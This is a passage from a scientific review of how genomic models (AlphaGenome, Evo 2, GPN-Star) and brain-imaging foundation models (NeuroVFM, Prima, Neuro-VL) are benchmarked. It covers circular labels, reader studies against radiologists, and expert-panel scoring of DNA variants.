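The labels in ClinVar, OMIM and HGMD, three databases of disease variants, record expert judgements. Experts base these judgements on family histories, laboratory results and computed scores. The 2015 guidelines from the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics allow laboratories to count agreement between prediction programs as supporting evidence. A new model can therefore score higher because it resembles an older program whose scores influenced the labels.

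This can even change which of two models comes first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old program decided the labels of 20% of the variants in a test and that the other labels are correct. Model A is right about 80% of variants and agrees with the old program 95% of the time. Model B is right about 82% and agrees with it 80% of the time. Their apparent accuracies are

A: 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 83%

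B: 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 82%

so the worse model wins. Evo 2's unlabelled scores are not immune to this. The model never saw a ClinVar label, but many older programs measure how well evolution has preserved a letter, which is also what Evo 2 learns.

Variant frequency raises the same difficulty, because experts treat a variant that many healthy people carry as probably harmless. AlphaMissense and its rival PrimateAI-3D also learned from variant frequencies, so their predictions rest partly on the same evidence as the labels. When Ye, Benegas and colleagues adjusted GPN-Star's scores with the same kind of frequency data, it overtook PrimateAI-3D on ClinVar and came close to AlphaMissense. AlphaMissense and PrimateAI-3D also did very well on laboratory assays of protein changes, so their lead over the unadjusted GPN-Star on ClinVar is partly genuine. But GPN-Star clearly beat them at a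 task with different labels, finding the missense variants that probably cause differences in traits among UK Biobank volunteers.

One should therefore be careful with near-perfect scores on clinical databases. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, reports a ranking probability of 0.997 on 839,000 ClinVar variants for a classifier trained on Evo 2's embeddings. This mainly shows that the classifier can reproduce the database's labels. Doctors most need help with variants that experts have not been able to classify, and a test on classified variants leaves those out. Goodfire also reports that the classifier works on laboratory data for four genes, including BRCA1, which is better evidence that it has learned biology.

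Laboratory assays avoid circularity because a cell's survival doesn't depend on anyone's prediction, but they have a narrower scope. The BRCA1 experiment measured one function in one kind of cell, so a variant that is harmless there could still matter in breast tissue.

### How AlphaGenome scores a variant

AlphaGenome learned directly from laboratory measurements. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* describes how it predicts 5,930 sets of readings for human cells or 1,128 for mouse cells. These cover eleven kinds of output, including how much RNA a cell makes from each gene, where it splices the RNA, which stretches of DNA are accessible, which proteins bind to them, and which distant stretches touch. The model's input of a million DNA letters is long enough to include a gene and most of the distant switches, called enhancers, that control it. Of 471 enhancer–gene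 pairs confirmed by experiments, 465 fit within that length.

Earlier models could not combine long inputs with fine detail. SpliceAI makes a prediction for every DNA letter but takes in only about 10,000 letters. Enformer takes in roughly 200,000 letters and Borzoi roughly 500,000, but they average their predictions over blocks of 128 and 32 letters respectively. AlphaGenome predicts RNA, splicing and DNA accessibility for single letters, and uses larger blocks for less detailed measurements.

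To score a variant, the program makes all its predictions for the usual sequence, repeats them for the changed sequence, and compares the two. For gene activity, the score is a log-fold change,

score = log(predicted RNA with the variant / predicted RNA without it),

so zero means no effect and a negative score means lower activity. The user can choose the cell type. In *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation*, for example, researchers scored variants that might affect RHD, a blood-group gene, in a cell line where the gene is active. An unlabelled score from a genomic language model offers no such choice.

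To build AlphaGenome, its developers first trained a group of "teacher" models on the measurements, then trained a single "student" model to reproduce the teachers' predictions for randomly mutated DNA. The mutations exposed the student to sequences that differ from the reference genome. Without them, its score for predicting whether a variant raises or lowers gene activity fell by 0.06. The finished model predicts a variant's effects in under a second on one GPU.

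### What AlphaGenome won

AlphaGenome matched or beat the best available model in 25 of 26 tests of variant effects, though the margins varied widely. The table gives six of the results. "Ranking" is the ranking probability used earlier. "Precision" is the share of flagged variants that are real cases, averaged over different flagging thresholds. Guessing would give a precision equal to the share of real cases in the dataset.

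| Task | Measure | AlphaGenome | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a variant raise or lower a gene's activity? | Ranking | 0.80 | 0.75 (Borzoi) |
| By how much, and in which direction? | Rank correlation | 0.49 | 0.39 (Borzoi) |
| Variants that change where RNA ends | Precision | 0.629 | 0.621 (Borzoi) |
| Harmful ClinVar variants near splice sites | Precision | 0.57 | 0.55 (Pangolin) |
| Harmful ClinVar variants farther from splice sites | Precision | 0.66 | 0.64 (Pangolin) |
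| Variants that disrupt splicing in a laboratory assay | Precision | 0.51 | 0.54 (Pangolin) |

Progress on gene activity is substantial. If users accept only predictions confident enough to be right 90% of the time about whether a variant raises or lowers gene activity, AlphaGenome covers 41% of the known variants and Borzoi 19%. AlphaGenome's lead on splicing is small, and it lost only to Pangolin, a specialised splicing model, on the laboratory assay.

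AlphaGenome is much better at predicting the direction of a variant's effect than its size. On 17,675 variants that influence gene activity, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the measured effects. When the developers compared only the sizes of the effects, the correlation dropped to 0.10. The drop was smaller for variants that change how accessible the DNA is, from 0.74 to 0.45 on a different correlation measure. Users can get considerably better results by keeping only the most confident predictions about gene activity, for which the correlation with direction included was 0.73.

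The developers chose these tests, so outside checks are valuable. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* reports one. The researchers put short DNA fragments into lung cells and measured how strongly each one activated a reporter gene. Of the 166 variants in active fragments, 29 changed the activity. AlphaGenome predicted a notable effect of some kind for 18 of those 29 (62%) and for 64 of the other 137 (47%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its predicted changes in RNA had a correlation of −0.17 with the measured effects and a ranking probability of 0.52, about the same as guessing.

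That is a poor result, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because the model predicts the RNA of genes in their natural surroundings, and the fragments had been removed from theirs. AlphaGenome's developers used a similar set of fragment experiments, in which its predictions of accessibility had a correlation of 0.57 with the measurements, about as good as those of competing models. Accessibility may be the better output for this kind of test.

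Google has since applied the model to the whole genome. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) contains predictions for 9 billion variants, which is every possible swap of one letter. It ranks them by a score that combines AlphaGenome with AlphaMissense. Fortune (2026) explains that a score of 10 puts a variant in the top 10% and a score of 30 puts it in the top thousandth, which fits

score = −10 · log₁₀(share of variants with an equal or stronger predicted effect).

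About 9 million variants therefore score 30 or more, regardless of how many cause disease. Scientific American calls the atlas far less accurate than AlphaFold's database of protein shapes. It reports that Žiga Avsec, who leads Google DeepMind's genomics work, sees the atlas as a starting point for research.

### Rivals that compare many species

Biologists were finding important DNA letters long before genomic language models, by searching alignments like those RAGenome retrieves for positions that have changed less often than expected by chance. PhyloP and PhastCons, the best-known programs for this, use no neural network and are good examples of the conventional methods that a foundation model has to beat.

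GPN-Star adds a neural network to this approach. It learns to fill in hidden letters from the surrounding sequence and the matching letters in other species, taking into account how closely the species are related. It can therefore distinguish two changes at the same perfectly preserved position, which PhyloP cannot. Its largest version took several days to train on 8 GPUs. According to Ye, Benegas and colleagues, Evo 2 took several months on more than 2,000 faster GPUs.

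The model has separate versions trained on vertebrate, mammal and primate genomes, and the best choice depends on the task. The vertebrate version did best on changes to proteins, which evolve slowly. The mammal version did best on noncoding disease variants, because the DNA switches that control genes evolve faster and distant relatives often lack them. The primate version was best at finding DNA that contributes to common traits.

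GPN-Star was best at picking out noncoding disease variants from OMIM and HGMD. Enformer, Borzoi and AlphaGenome did much worse than the alignment-based methods, including conservation scores that predate foundation models, and the gap was widest for distant enhancers. On noncoding variants that probably influence traits in UK Biobank, AlphaGenome did moderately well and Evo 2 did rather poorly.

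This seems to contradict Evo 2's first place on noncoding ClinVar variants, but the tests differ. Evo 2 was compared with GPN-MSA, the predecessor of GPN-Star, and ClinVar over-represents well-studied variants. The later test used variants common in the population as its harmless examples. Each team also tested its own model. A third team's RAGenome comparison also put GPN-Star well ahead of the smaller version of Evo 2 on ClinVar, which gives the claim for GPN-Star some independent support.

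AlphaGenome may have learned a lot from its measurements despite its weak result on disease variants. It would be right to predict a large effect for a variant that doubles a gene's activity in liver cells, even if the variant harms nobody. Conservation shows that a letter has mattered to survival, but not what it does or in which tissues. A biologist could therefore use GPN-Star to choose which of a patient's variants to examine, and AlphaGenome to guess which genes and tissues those variants affect.

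Earlier experiments on an oncogene called TAL1 provide one check on AlphaGenome. In some leukaemia patients, a small insertion 7,500 DNA letters from the gene creates a new enhancer. AlphaGenome predicted the chemical tags of an active enhancer at that position and higher TAL1 activity, and both predictions match the experiments. It also linked the effect to a new binding site for a protein called MYB. Researchers already knew this mechanism, so the model did not discover it.

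Alignments handle insertions, deletions and larger rearrangements badly, while Evo 2 can score all these variants without an alignment. Veiner and Supek add that alignments take a lot of resources to build and are unreliable in repetitive DNA. After reviewing the main benchmarks, they conclude that no single model dominates and that training data and a design suited to the task often matter more than model size.

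### Predicting differences between people

The hardest test is to predict from two people's genomes which of them has the higher activity of a given gene. It is easily confused with a much simpler test, which compares different genes in the same person. A model can predict that, in liver cells, a gene for a liver enzyme is far more active than a gene for an eye pigment, and across thousands of genes its predictions will correlate well with measurements from any person. That correlation would be just as high if everybody had the same genome. To test whether a model can predict differences between people, researchers have to correlate predicted and measured activity across people, one gene at a time.

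In 2023, Sara Mostafavi's group at the University of Washington and Nilah Ioannidis's group at the University of California, Berkeley, each published this test for Enformer and similar models. Both used the genomes of hundreds of people whose gene activity other researchers had measured. The models predicted differences in activity between genes well, but they predicted differences between people badly. For many genes, they gave higher values to the people with lower activity. Simple linear methods, which fit a weight to each common variant near a gene, predicted the differences between people better.

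The wrong directions can come from one error. A single variant often causes most of the inherited difference in a gene's activity, so a model that gets the direction of that variant's effect wrong ranks all the people in reverse.

The many variants that do nothing are a further problem. A million-letter stretch contains about a thousand differences between two people, and most have no effect on the gene in question. Suppose a model gives each of them a small random error of 0.01. The errors add up to about

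0.01 × √1,000 ≈ 0.3,

which is enough to hide a real effect of the same size. AlphaGenome's tests on gene activity mostly avoid this problem, because they present variants that statistical analysis has already singled out. When the model had to separate those variants from others nearby, it was only about as good as Borzoi until the developers trained an additional classifier on its scores.

Training data are an obvious cause. Sequence-to-function models are trained on a reference genome, which contains thousands of genes but only one version of each. In 2025, Mostafavi's group tried to fix this by training networks on personal genomes paired with measurements from the same people. Predictions improved for new people, but the networks had picked out useful variants near each gene, much as linear methods already do, and had not learned rules that worked for other genes.

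AlphaGenome may do better, since it predicts the direction of effects more accurately than the models of 2023. Its developers had not tested it on personal genomes when they published, and they call this task a known weakness of such models. They also say it still has difficulty with switches more than 100,000 letters away from the genes they control and with differences between tissues.

### From gene activity to a person's traits

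Even a perfect prediction of gene activity would be far from enough to predict a person's traits. Height, blood pressure and the risk of most common diseases depend on many genes as well as development and the environment, and AlphaGenome predicts none of these traits.

AlphaGenome can help interpret studies of traits. Geneticists have found thousands of places in the genome where variants are associated with a disease or trait, usually without knowing which gene is responsible. AlphaGenome's developers examined 18,537 such groups of variants. For 49% of them, the model confidently predicted whether at least one variant raises or lowers the activity of a plausible gene. Under a stricter rule, which weights each variant by the probability that it is the cause, the share was 11%. At the confidence threshold used, the model gets about 80% of directions right on known variants. These predictions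 are hypotheses for laboratories to test, and they concern genes, not a patient's prospects.

GPN-Star gave a smaller but more direct benefit. Ye, Benegas and colleagues added its scores to DeepRVAT, a program for finding genes in which rare variants affect a trait. In data from 161,822 people and 34 traits, the average number of significant genes rose from 383 to 402. The number that larger studies had also found rose from 338 to 353, so most of the additional genes are probably real. DeepRVAT already used AlphaMissense and several other scores, so a 5% gain is respectable.

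### Laboratory tests of designed sequences

A model that has learned how DNA works should be able to write functional DNA, and laboratories can check this by making the sequence and testing it. Success is easiest to show for a single gene or switch. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* reports that some new bacterial genes from Evo 1.5, an extended version of the first Evo, worked in laboratory tests.

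*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports that sequences designed for more complex organisms produced the intended patterns of accessible DNA in experiments, a test of local function. Evo 2 generated the candidates, and sequence-to-function models guided the choice among them. Natural and scrambled sequences would be useful controls in such experiments. To measure Evo 2's own contribution, researchers would also have to compare its designs with random sequences chosen by the same sequence-to-function models.

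An accessible stretch of DNA is far from a working genome. Brixi and colleagues used Evo 2 to generate 250 versions of the DNA in human mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, and software found the right numbers of genes in them. They also generated sequences of around 600,000 letters, about as long as the genome of a very simple bacterium, and used software to look for recognisable genes. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* points out that nobody had made any of these genomes and tested them in living cells. It also warns that a model may do well on such checks by reproducing relatives of its training sequences. A genome can contain all the expected genes and still fail because one essential gene doesn't work or because the genes are active in the wrong amounts.

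The exception is the smallest genomes. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that 16 of about 300 designed genomes for viruses that infect bacteria had produced working viruses, a success rate of around 5%. The designs were modelled on a well-studied natural virus with a genome of only about 5,000 letters. The simple bacterium's genome is about a hundred times as long, and a bacterium also has to run its own metabolism, while a virus can use its host's.

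## Comparisons with human experts

Laboratory measurements can show whether a model is right, but showing whether it does better than an expert requires a reader study. In a reader study, experts and a model judge the same cases, and researchers score both against the same answers. Radiologists have taken part in such studies for decades, so researchers could most easily compare a model of the brain with human experts on structural MRI and computed tomography (CT, which builds a three-dimensional picture from X-rays).

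### How a reader study works

Researchers collect past cases with known answers, remove anything that gives the answer away, and ask several experts to read them all. They need several because experts often differ from each other as much as the typical expert differs from the model. They calculate each reader's sensitivity, the share of ill patients the reader catches, and specificity, the share of healthy patients the reader clears. If the study also tests experts who use the model, each expert reads the cases twice, several weeks apart, so they forget the first reading.

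The mix of cases affects how accurate a reader appears. Emergencies are rare in an ordinary week, so researchers usually add more to their test sets. A reader who catches 90% of urgent scans and wrongly flags 10% of the others will be right about 82% of the flagged scans if a third of the set is urgent, but only about 57% if 13% of it is. Readers may also behave differently when no patient depends on them. In 2008, David Gur and colleagues found that radiologists read mammograms better in the clinic than in a laboratory study.

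Time limits can matter even more. In CAMELYON16, a contest published in 2017, eleven pathologists had about two hours to search 129 slides for breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. On average, their chance of rating a diseased case above a healthy one was 0.81, and the best program's was 0.99. A pathologist with no time limit, who took about 30 hours, reached 0.97, so the time limit apparently accounted for most of the program's lead.

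Radiologists normally know why a doctor ordered a scan, so a study that hides the patient's history puts them at a disadvantage. Models benefit from the history too. *Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data* (Lyu, Harake et al., 2025) found that including the history raised the ranking probability of its MRI model, Prima, from 0.90 to 0.92.

The hardest problem is the source of the answers. A biopsy or the later course of the disease would be best, but for most scans the only record is the original radiologist's report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reports are right about some yes-or-no finding in 94% of cases. A second radiologist who is also right 94% of the time, but whose mistakes are unrelated to those in the reports, agrees with them in

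0.94² + 0.06² = 89%

of cases. Now take a model that learned from such reports. It repeats the report's mistake in 4% of all cases and makes a mistake of its own in another 4%. It is right only 92% of the time, but it agrees with the reports in 94% of cases, so it beats the better reader by five points.

### Models trained on a hospital's archive

Much of the recent evidence on clinical brain scans comes from one laboratory at the University of Michigan. In *Health system learning enables generalist neuroimaging models*, Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained a model called NeuroVFM on 5.24 million MRI and CT volumes from 566,915 head and neck examinations, collected over more than two decades of ordinary care. One examination usually includes several volumes, because a scanner can show the same brain with different kinds of contrast.

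Like CortexMAE, NeuroVFM learns by predicting hidden patches, but it predicts a description of each patch instead of the signal itself. It uses a student and a teacher network, as Brain-Semantoks does. The student receives a small visible part of a volume, typically less than a fifth, and the teacher receives the whole volume. A third network then uses the student's output to predict the teacher's embeddings of the hidden patches. Training reduces

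loss = ‖P(S(x), positions of y) − T(whole volume) at y‖,

where x is the visible part, y is the hidden part, and S, T and P are the student, the teacher and the predicting network. The double bars stand for a measure of distance that gives less weight to very large errors than squaring would.

A network can do well at this task without reproducing all the noise in the scans. To test whether that helps, Kondepudi and colleagues trained the same network on the same scans to fill in the voxels instead. This version scored 1.55 points lower across the diagnoses they tested, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 100. This small but clear difference supports the case that Gijsen and colleagues made for fMRI. The main model needed fewer than 1,000 GPU-hours, which a university can afford.

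The test covered 156 diagnoses and more than 50,000 examinations from the year after the training data ended. With a probe trained on labelled scans, NeuroVFM's average ranking probability was 0.93 for CT and 0.92 for MRI. A probe on DINOv3, a model trained on 1.7 billion ordinary images, came within about 0.02 of those scores. With hundreds of thousands of labelled examinations, features learned from ordinary images work nearly as well as NeuroVFM's. Part of NeuroVFM's advantage was that it needed fewer positive examples to reach the same performance.

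Prima, the laboratory's earlier model, learned from 221,147 MRI examinations by matching each one to a summary of its report. Lyu and colleagues tested it on 52 diagnoses in 29,435 patients, again from the year after training. Its ranking probability ranged from 0.78 for arachnoid cysts, which are usually harmless, to nearly 1.00 for high-grade gliomas, a group of aggressive tumours. The test was offline, so it did not affect patients' care.

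No radiologist took either test. Language models extracted the diagnoses used as correct answers from the radiologists' reports, so the results measure agreement with the radiologists and provide little evidence about whether a model could beat them. Lyu and colleagues describe their study as only the first stage of certifying a medical AI system, a check of basic competence.

Researchers have compared BrainIAC, from Mass General Brigham in Boston, mainly with other models. Radiology Business' *New AI foundation model offers wide adaptability across neuroradiology* describes it as a general model that learns from unlabelled MRI scans. Its developers used 48,965 scans and seven tasks, including estimating brain age and predicting survival with a brain tumour. Comparisons with other models help developers choose a starting point, but they do not show how a radiologist would have done on the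 same tasks. It is unclear whether anyone is running a prospective trial, which would test BrainIAC on new patients as they arrive.

### Three hundred scans and three judges

Kondepudi and colleagues also connected NeuroVFM to an open language model, Qwen3-14B, and trained the combination to list the main findings in an examination. They compared its lists with those of two general-purpose models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 300 examinations. Experts had chosen these to include equal numbers of MRI and CT scans and equal numbers of unremarkable, routine and urgent cases.

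A language model then read each list, without the images, and sorted the patient into one of the three levels of urgency. The sorting was right 11 percentage points more often with NeuroVFM's lists than with GPT-5's, and 20 points more often than with Claude's. NeuroVFM made mistakes about key findings in roughly 10% of its reports, compared with 20% for GPT-5. Three clinicians who did not know which model had written each report preferred NeuroVFM's by more than two to one, and mostly agreed with each other.

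The general models were at a disadvantage because they accept only two-dimensional images. They therefore received every other slice at reduced resolution, and Claude received only about 96 slices per examination. But giving GPT-5 fifteen series of images instead of five improved its sorting only marginally, so the number of images probably doesn't explain most of its deficit.

Radiologists did not compete here either. They only wrote the original reports, which the three judges used as the standard. The judges were clinicians from neurosurgery departments, according to the affiliations in the 2025 preprint, *Health system learning achieves generalist neuroimaging models*, and were also co-authors of the study. Blinding prevents the obvious kind of favouritism, but a judge who has spent months with a model may recognise its style even in standardised text.

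### A week in the hospital

In January 2026, Kondepudi and colleagues ran a more realistic test. For one week, NeuroVFM and GPT-5 each wrote a report on every brain, head and neck scan at Michigan Medicine. The doctors treating the patients did not see the reports. Of the 1,155 patients, 155 had at least one critical finding, such as bleeding that might need urgent treatment.

A language model screened the reports against a list of critical findings and flagged any that might contain one. Clinicians then read the flagged reports, without seeing the scans, and decided which cases were urgent. This tests whether the reports contain enough information to act on.

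With NeuroVFM's reports, the screening flagged 187 patients. The clinicians correctly marked 134 of them as urgent and wrongly marked 13 others. From these counts,

sensitivity = 134 / 155 = 86.5%

specificity = 987 / 1,000 = 98.7%

and the average of the two is 92.6%. GPT-5's reports gave 71.2%.

The average matters less than the number of critical findings NeuroVFM missed. Its reports left out the critical finding for 21 patients, nearly one in seven of those who had one, and these patients would have gone unnoticed. Kondepudi and colleagues say this leaves room for improvement in a system that screens patients by itself.

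Nobody knows how many of the 155 a second radiologist would have missed. The radiologists' reports were the answer key, so the radiologists scored 100% by definition. To compare them with the model, researchers would have to settle the disagreements another way, perhaps by having a panel re-read the scans or by following the patients for several months.

A triage model may not need to beat a radiologist to be useful. At Michigan, the average wait for a finished report rose from about 18 hours in 2012 to more than two days in 2024, according to Lyu and colleagues. Prima processes an examination in under three seconds. A model that moves most emergencies to the front of the queue could help patients even if it misses more findings than a radiologist does, provided that a radiologist still reads every scan. It would do harm if doctors treated unflagged scans as normal.

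### Newer general-purpose models

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are 2025 models, and their successors do better. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, 2026), from the same Michigan laboratory, tested GPT-5.4 (March 2026), Google's open Gemma 4 and the laboratory's own model, Neuro-VL. The researchers trained Neuro-VL on about 910,000 examinations and on questions and answers that language models had written from the reports.

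The benchmark has 31,975 questions about the location, appearance and likely diagnosis of abnormalities. The scans come from Michigan and 24 public datasets. Zhao and colleagues grouped the questions into 17 combinations of task and data source. Averaged across these combinations, Neuro-VL beat GPT-5.4 by 15.9 percentage points, Gemma 4 by 16.9 and NeuroVFM by 23.0.

GPT-5.4 scored about 7 points higher than NeuroVFM, which had easily beaten GPT-5 in the earlier tests. The comparison put NeuroVFM at a slight disadvantage because it can only list findings. GPT-5.4 had to answer the questions from NeuroVFM's lists, so anything missing from a list was lost. Still, the reversal suggests that a specialist model's lead over general models can disappear within a year unless its developers keep improving it.

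Neuro-VL also had some advantage because its training had made it familiar with the test's format. The same family of language models wrote all of its training questions and many of the test questions. But it also did well on public datasets whose answers came from diagnoses and expert outlines of tumours, so familiarity probably does not explain its whole lead. The lead was smaller on comparisons between a patient's old and new scans, where Neuro-VL described changes correctly 87.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 81.6% of the time.

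A larger difference appeared when the question contained a false assumption. On 320 normal examinations, GPT-5.4 avoided inventing a serious abnormality 88% of the time when the question was neutral, but only 51% of the time when the question assumed an abnormality and named its location. Neuro-VL stayed at 96 to 97%. In patients with a tumour or stroke, suggesting the wrong diagnosis cut GPT-5.4's success rate from nearly 100% to 45%, and Neuro-VL's from 95% to 90%. Part of Neuro-VL's resistance comes from its training, in which Zhao and colleagues included examples of this kind.

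This matters for the design of reader studies, because a patient's history contains such assumptions. Leaving out the history underrates readers who use it well, while including only accurate histories overrates readers who simply repeat them. Radiologists can also be swayed by what a referring doctor suspects, and a study could test whether they resist this better than Neuro-VL does. Zhao and colleagues have begun studying how clinicians work with the model, but their published tests don't compare it with humans.

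### Comparisons at a distance

When developers haven't tested a model directly against radiologists, they sometimes compare it with radiologists' published results from other studies. The NeuroVFM preprint does this for acute stroke and bleeding from a burst aneurysm on CT, and describes the model as comparable to expert neuroradiologists.

The patients were different, which already makes such a comparison rough. The scoring also favours the model. Older studies usually give only a radiologist's sensitivity and specificity, so the preprint approximates the ranking probability by

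(sensitivity + specificity) / 2.

The average of sensitivity and specificity equals the area under an ROC curve drawn with straight lines through a single point. A model gives a graded score, so its curve has many points and usually lies above those lines. Suppose a radiologist and a model both catch 85% of strokes and correctly clear 85% of the other patients. The radiologist's area is 0.85. If the model's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for patients with a stroke and one for the rest, its area is 0.93. The model leads by 0.08 even though the two perform equally well at the radiologist's threshold.

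Similarly, Prima's score of 0.92 does not show that it nearly matches expert neuroradiologists, who are more than 94% accurate in studies that Lyu and colleagues cite. Prima's score is the probability that it ranks a random case with a disease above a random case without it, while accuracy can be high simply because a disease is rare.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) come closer to a human comparison in *A multi-modal foundation model for brain disease diagnosis and medical imaging*. Their model, Brainfound, was trained on more than 10 million slices of brain CT and MRI from a Chinese hospital. They report that its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about brain images was 48% better than the leading rival model's and approached that of expert physicians. The physicians were therefore still ahead, and multiple-choice questions are easier than ordinary scan reading, where nobody supplies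 a list of possible answers.

Narrower programs had beaten some radiologists years earlier. In 2019 Weicheng Kuo and colleagues trained a network to find bleeding on 4,396 head CT scans, then tested it on 200 others that four radiologists also read. The network had a 0.99 probability of ranking a scan with bleeding above one without, and it did better than two of the four radiologists. Bleeding is bright on CT and fairly common, so this was a favourable task. The newer foundation models cover far more diagnoses, but their developers have yet to show that the models match radiologists across that range.

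### Features that experts had not noticed

Models can very quickly surpass people at tasks that people have never had a reason to practise. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on photographs of the retina from about 284,000 patients. It could identify a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97 and estimate age to within 3.3 years on average. Eye doctors had not known that the photographs contained such clear information about sex.

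Judy Gichoya and colleagues similarly found in 2022 that neural networks could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists can't do. The networks achieved AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99, and differences in body mass index and disease explained little of this performance. The networks could still identify race after the researchers filtered the images so heavily that people could hardly see any anatomy in them.

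Later work has explained some of the cues. In 2020 Takehiro Yamashita and colleagues measured visible features of retinal photographs, such as the colour around the optic disc and the angles of the blood vessels. A simple regression on those features distinguished men from women much better than chance, though less accurately than the network. In 2021 Edward Korot and colleagues found that a network was less accurate at this in eyes with disease of the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, which suggests that it relies partly on that area. Some of the cues were therefore visible to doctors, who had never needed to look for them and might narrow the gap with training.

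William Lotter showed in 2024 that a network's predictions of race depend partly on how hospitals take and process X-rays, and that correcting for this reduced differences in missed diagnoses between groups. Yuzhe Yang and colleagues reported the same year that models that encode race or age more strongly also tend to have larger gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups. This ability, which experts lack, can therefore make a model worse at diagnosis.

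These results support the evolutionary argument in one respect, since models can use information that human vision misses, but this may not make them better at anything useful. Poplin and colleagues' study contains a good test of this, because they also used the network to predict which patients would have a heart attack, a stroke or another major cardiovascular event within five years. Its ranking probability was 0.70, compared with 0.72 for a standard risk calculator that uses facts such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol.

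The same photographs and much the same method gave a near-perfect score for identifying sex, which a clinic can look up in its records, but only tied with a conventional method for predicting heart attacks, which is what doctors care about. The reasons are fairly general. Every photograph comes with a correct label for sex, and each sex makes up about half of the examples. Heart attacks are rare and depend on many things that leave no trace in the eye or have not happened yet, so even the best possible predictions of them would be much less accurate.

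Brain scans show a similar pattern. Prima estimates age from a clinical MRI with an average error of 5.6 years, which may well be better than most radiologists could do. Hospitals already know their patients' ages, but researchers hope that a brain that looks too old for its age is an early sign of disease. Recognising dementia is more useful, and NeuroVFM did it well in two groups of patients from outside its training data, with ranking probabilities of 0.93 and 0.88. But the test separates healthy people from people with clear dementia, whom a doctor could usually identify with a short interview. Predicting which patients with mild memory problems will get worse would be far more valuable, but a model would then have to be compared with the doctor's interview, which is much harder to beat than a radiologist's estimate of age.

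### Expert panels for DNA variants

In genetics, the closest equivalent to a radiologist is a panel of specialists who decide whether a variant causes disease. They classify it as pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain, likely benign or benign. ClinGen, an international project, runs such panels for individual genes and diseases.

Like the experts behind ClinVar's labels, a panel weighs family histories, laboratory results, computer predictions, how common the variant is in healthy people, and whether the variant is new in a child whose parents are healthy. The 2015 guidelines grade each piece of evidence from supporting to very strong and specify which combinations are enough for each class.

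In 2018 Sean Tavtigian and colleagues showed that these rules closely resemble a calculation with probabilities. They start from a 10% chance that a variant is harmful. The evidence then multiplies the odds by

K = 350^(a/8 + b/4 + c/2 + d),

where a, b, c and d are the numbers of supporting, moderate, strong and very strong pieces of evidence that the variant is harmful. The resulting probability is

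p = 0.1·K / (0.1·K + 0.9).

A variant needs a probability of at least 90% to count as likely pathogenic and more than 99% to count as pathogenic.

A computer prediction traditionally counts as one supporting piece of evidence, which raises the probability from 10% to only 19%. In 2022 Vikas Pejaver and colleagues found that the most extreme scores from several prediction programs qualify as strong evidence. That would raise the probability to 68%, so under these rules even an excellent prediction can't reach 90% alone. Adding one moderate piece of evidence from another source, such as the variant's absence from large collections of healthy people's genomes, brings it to 90%.

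Comparing a genome model with an expert panel would be unfair because the panel has the family history and laboratory results, while the model has only the DNA sequence. Losing to the panel would not show that the model is bad at interpreting DNA. A fairer comparison would be with a geneticist using the usual databases and software, who in practice would consult conservation scores and probably other models.

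The panels' decisions also tend to serve as the answers against which programs are scored. A challenge run by the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, a series of blind tests for prediction programs, asked teams to predict how the ENIGMA expert panel would classify variants in BRCA1 and BRCA2. The test was careful because teams had to submit their predictions before they saw the panel's decisions. But as with the comparisons on ClinVar, no program could be shown to be better than the experts.

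It is unclear whether anyone has directly tested a panel against a model. As in the forecasting question proposed earlier, both could estimate how likely each of a few hundred uncertain variants is to be harmful, and a laboratory could then measure the variants. The BRCA1 experiment would have suited this well, since many of its variants had no clinical record. The test would somewhat favour the model, because panels do best on variants with affected families, and most of these variants would have none.

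### Recordings that nobody reads

None of the studies of voxel-level fMRI and single-neuron recordings described in the earlier sections included human competitors. Models can be compared with people on scalp EEG because neurologists already read it, looking for spikes and slow waves in a couple of dozen traces, mainly to diagnose epilepsy. In 2023 Jesper Tveit and colleagues tested a network called SCORE-AI on 100 recordings that eleven experts had also classified, and found it about as accurate as the experts. SCORE-AI was an ordinary network trained on more than 30,000 labelled recordings, so it learned from people what counts as an abnormal EEG.

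Language models have also outperformed neuroscientists at predicting the results of experiments. In a 2024 study, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues gave both groups pairs of abstracts from neuroscience papers, each pair containing a genuine abstract and a version with altered results. The models picked the genuine one 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for the experts. However, the models used only text, not brain recordings.
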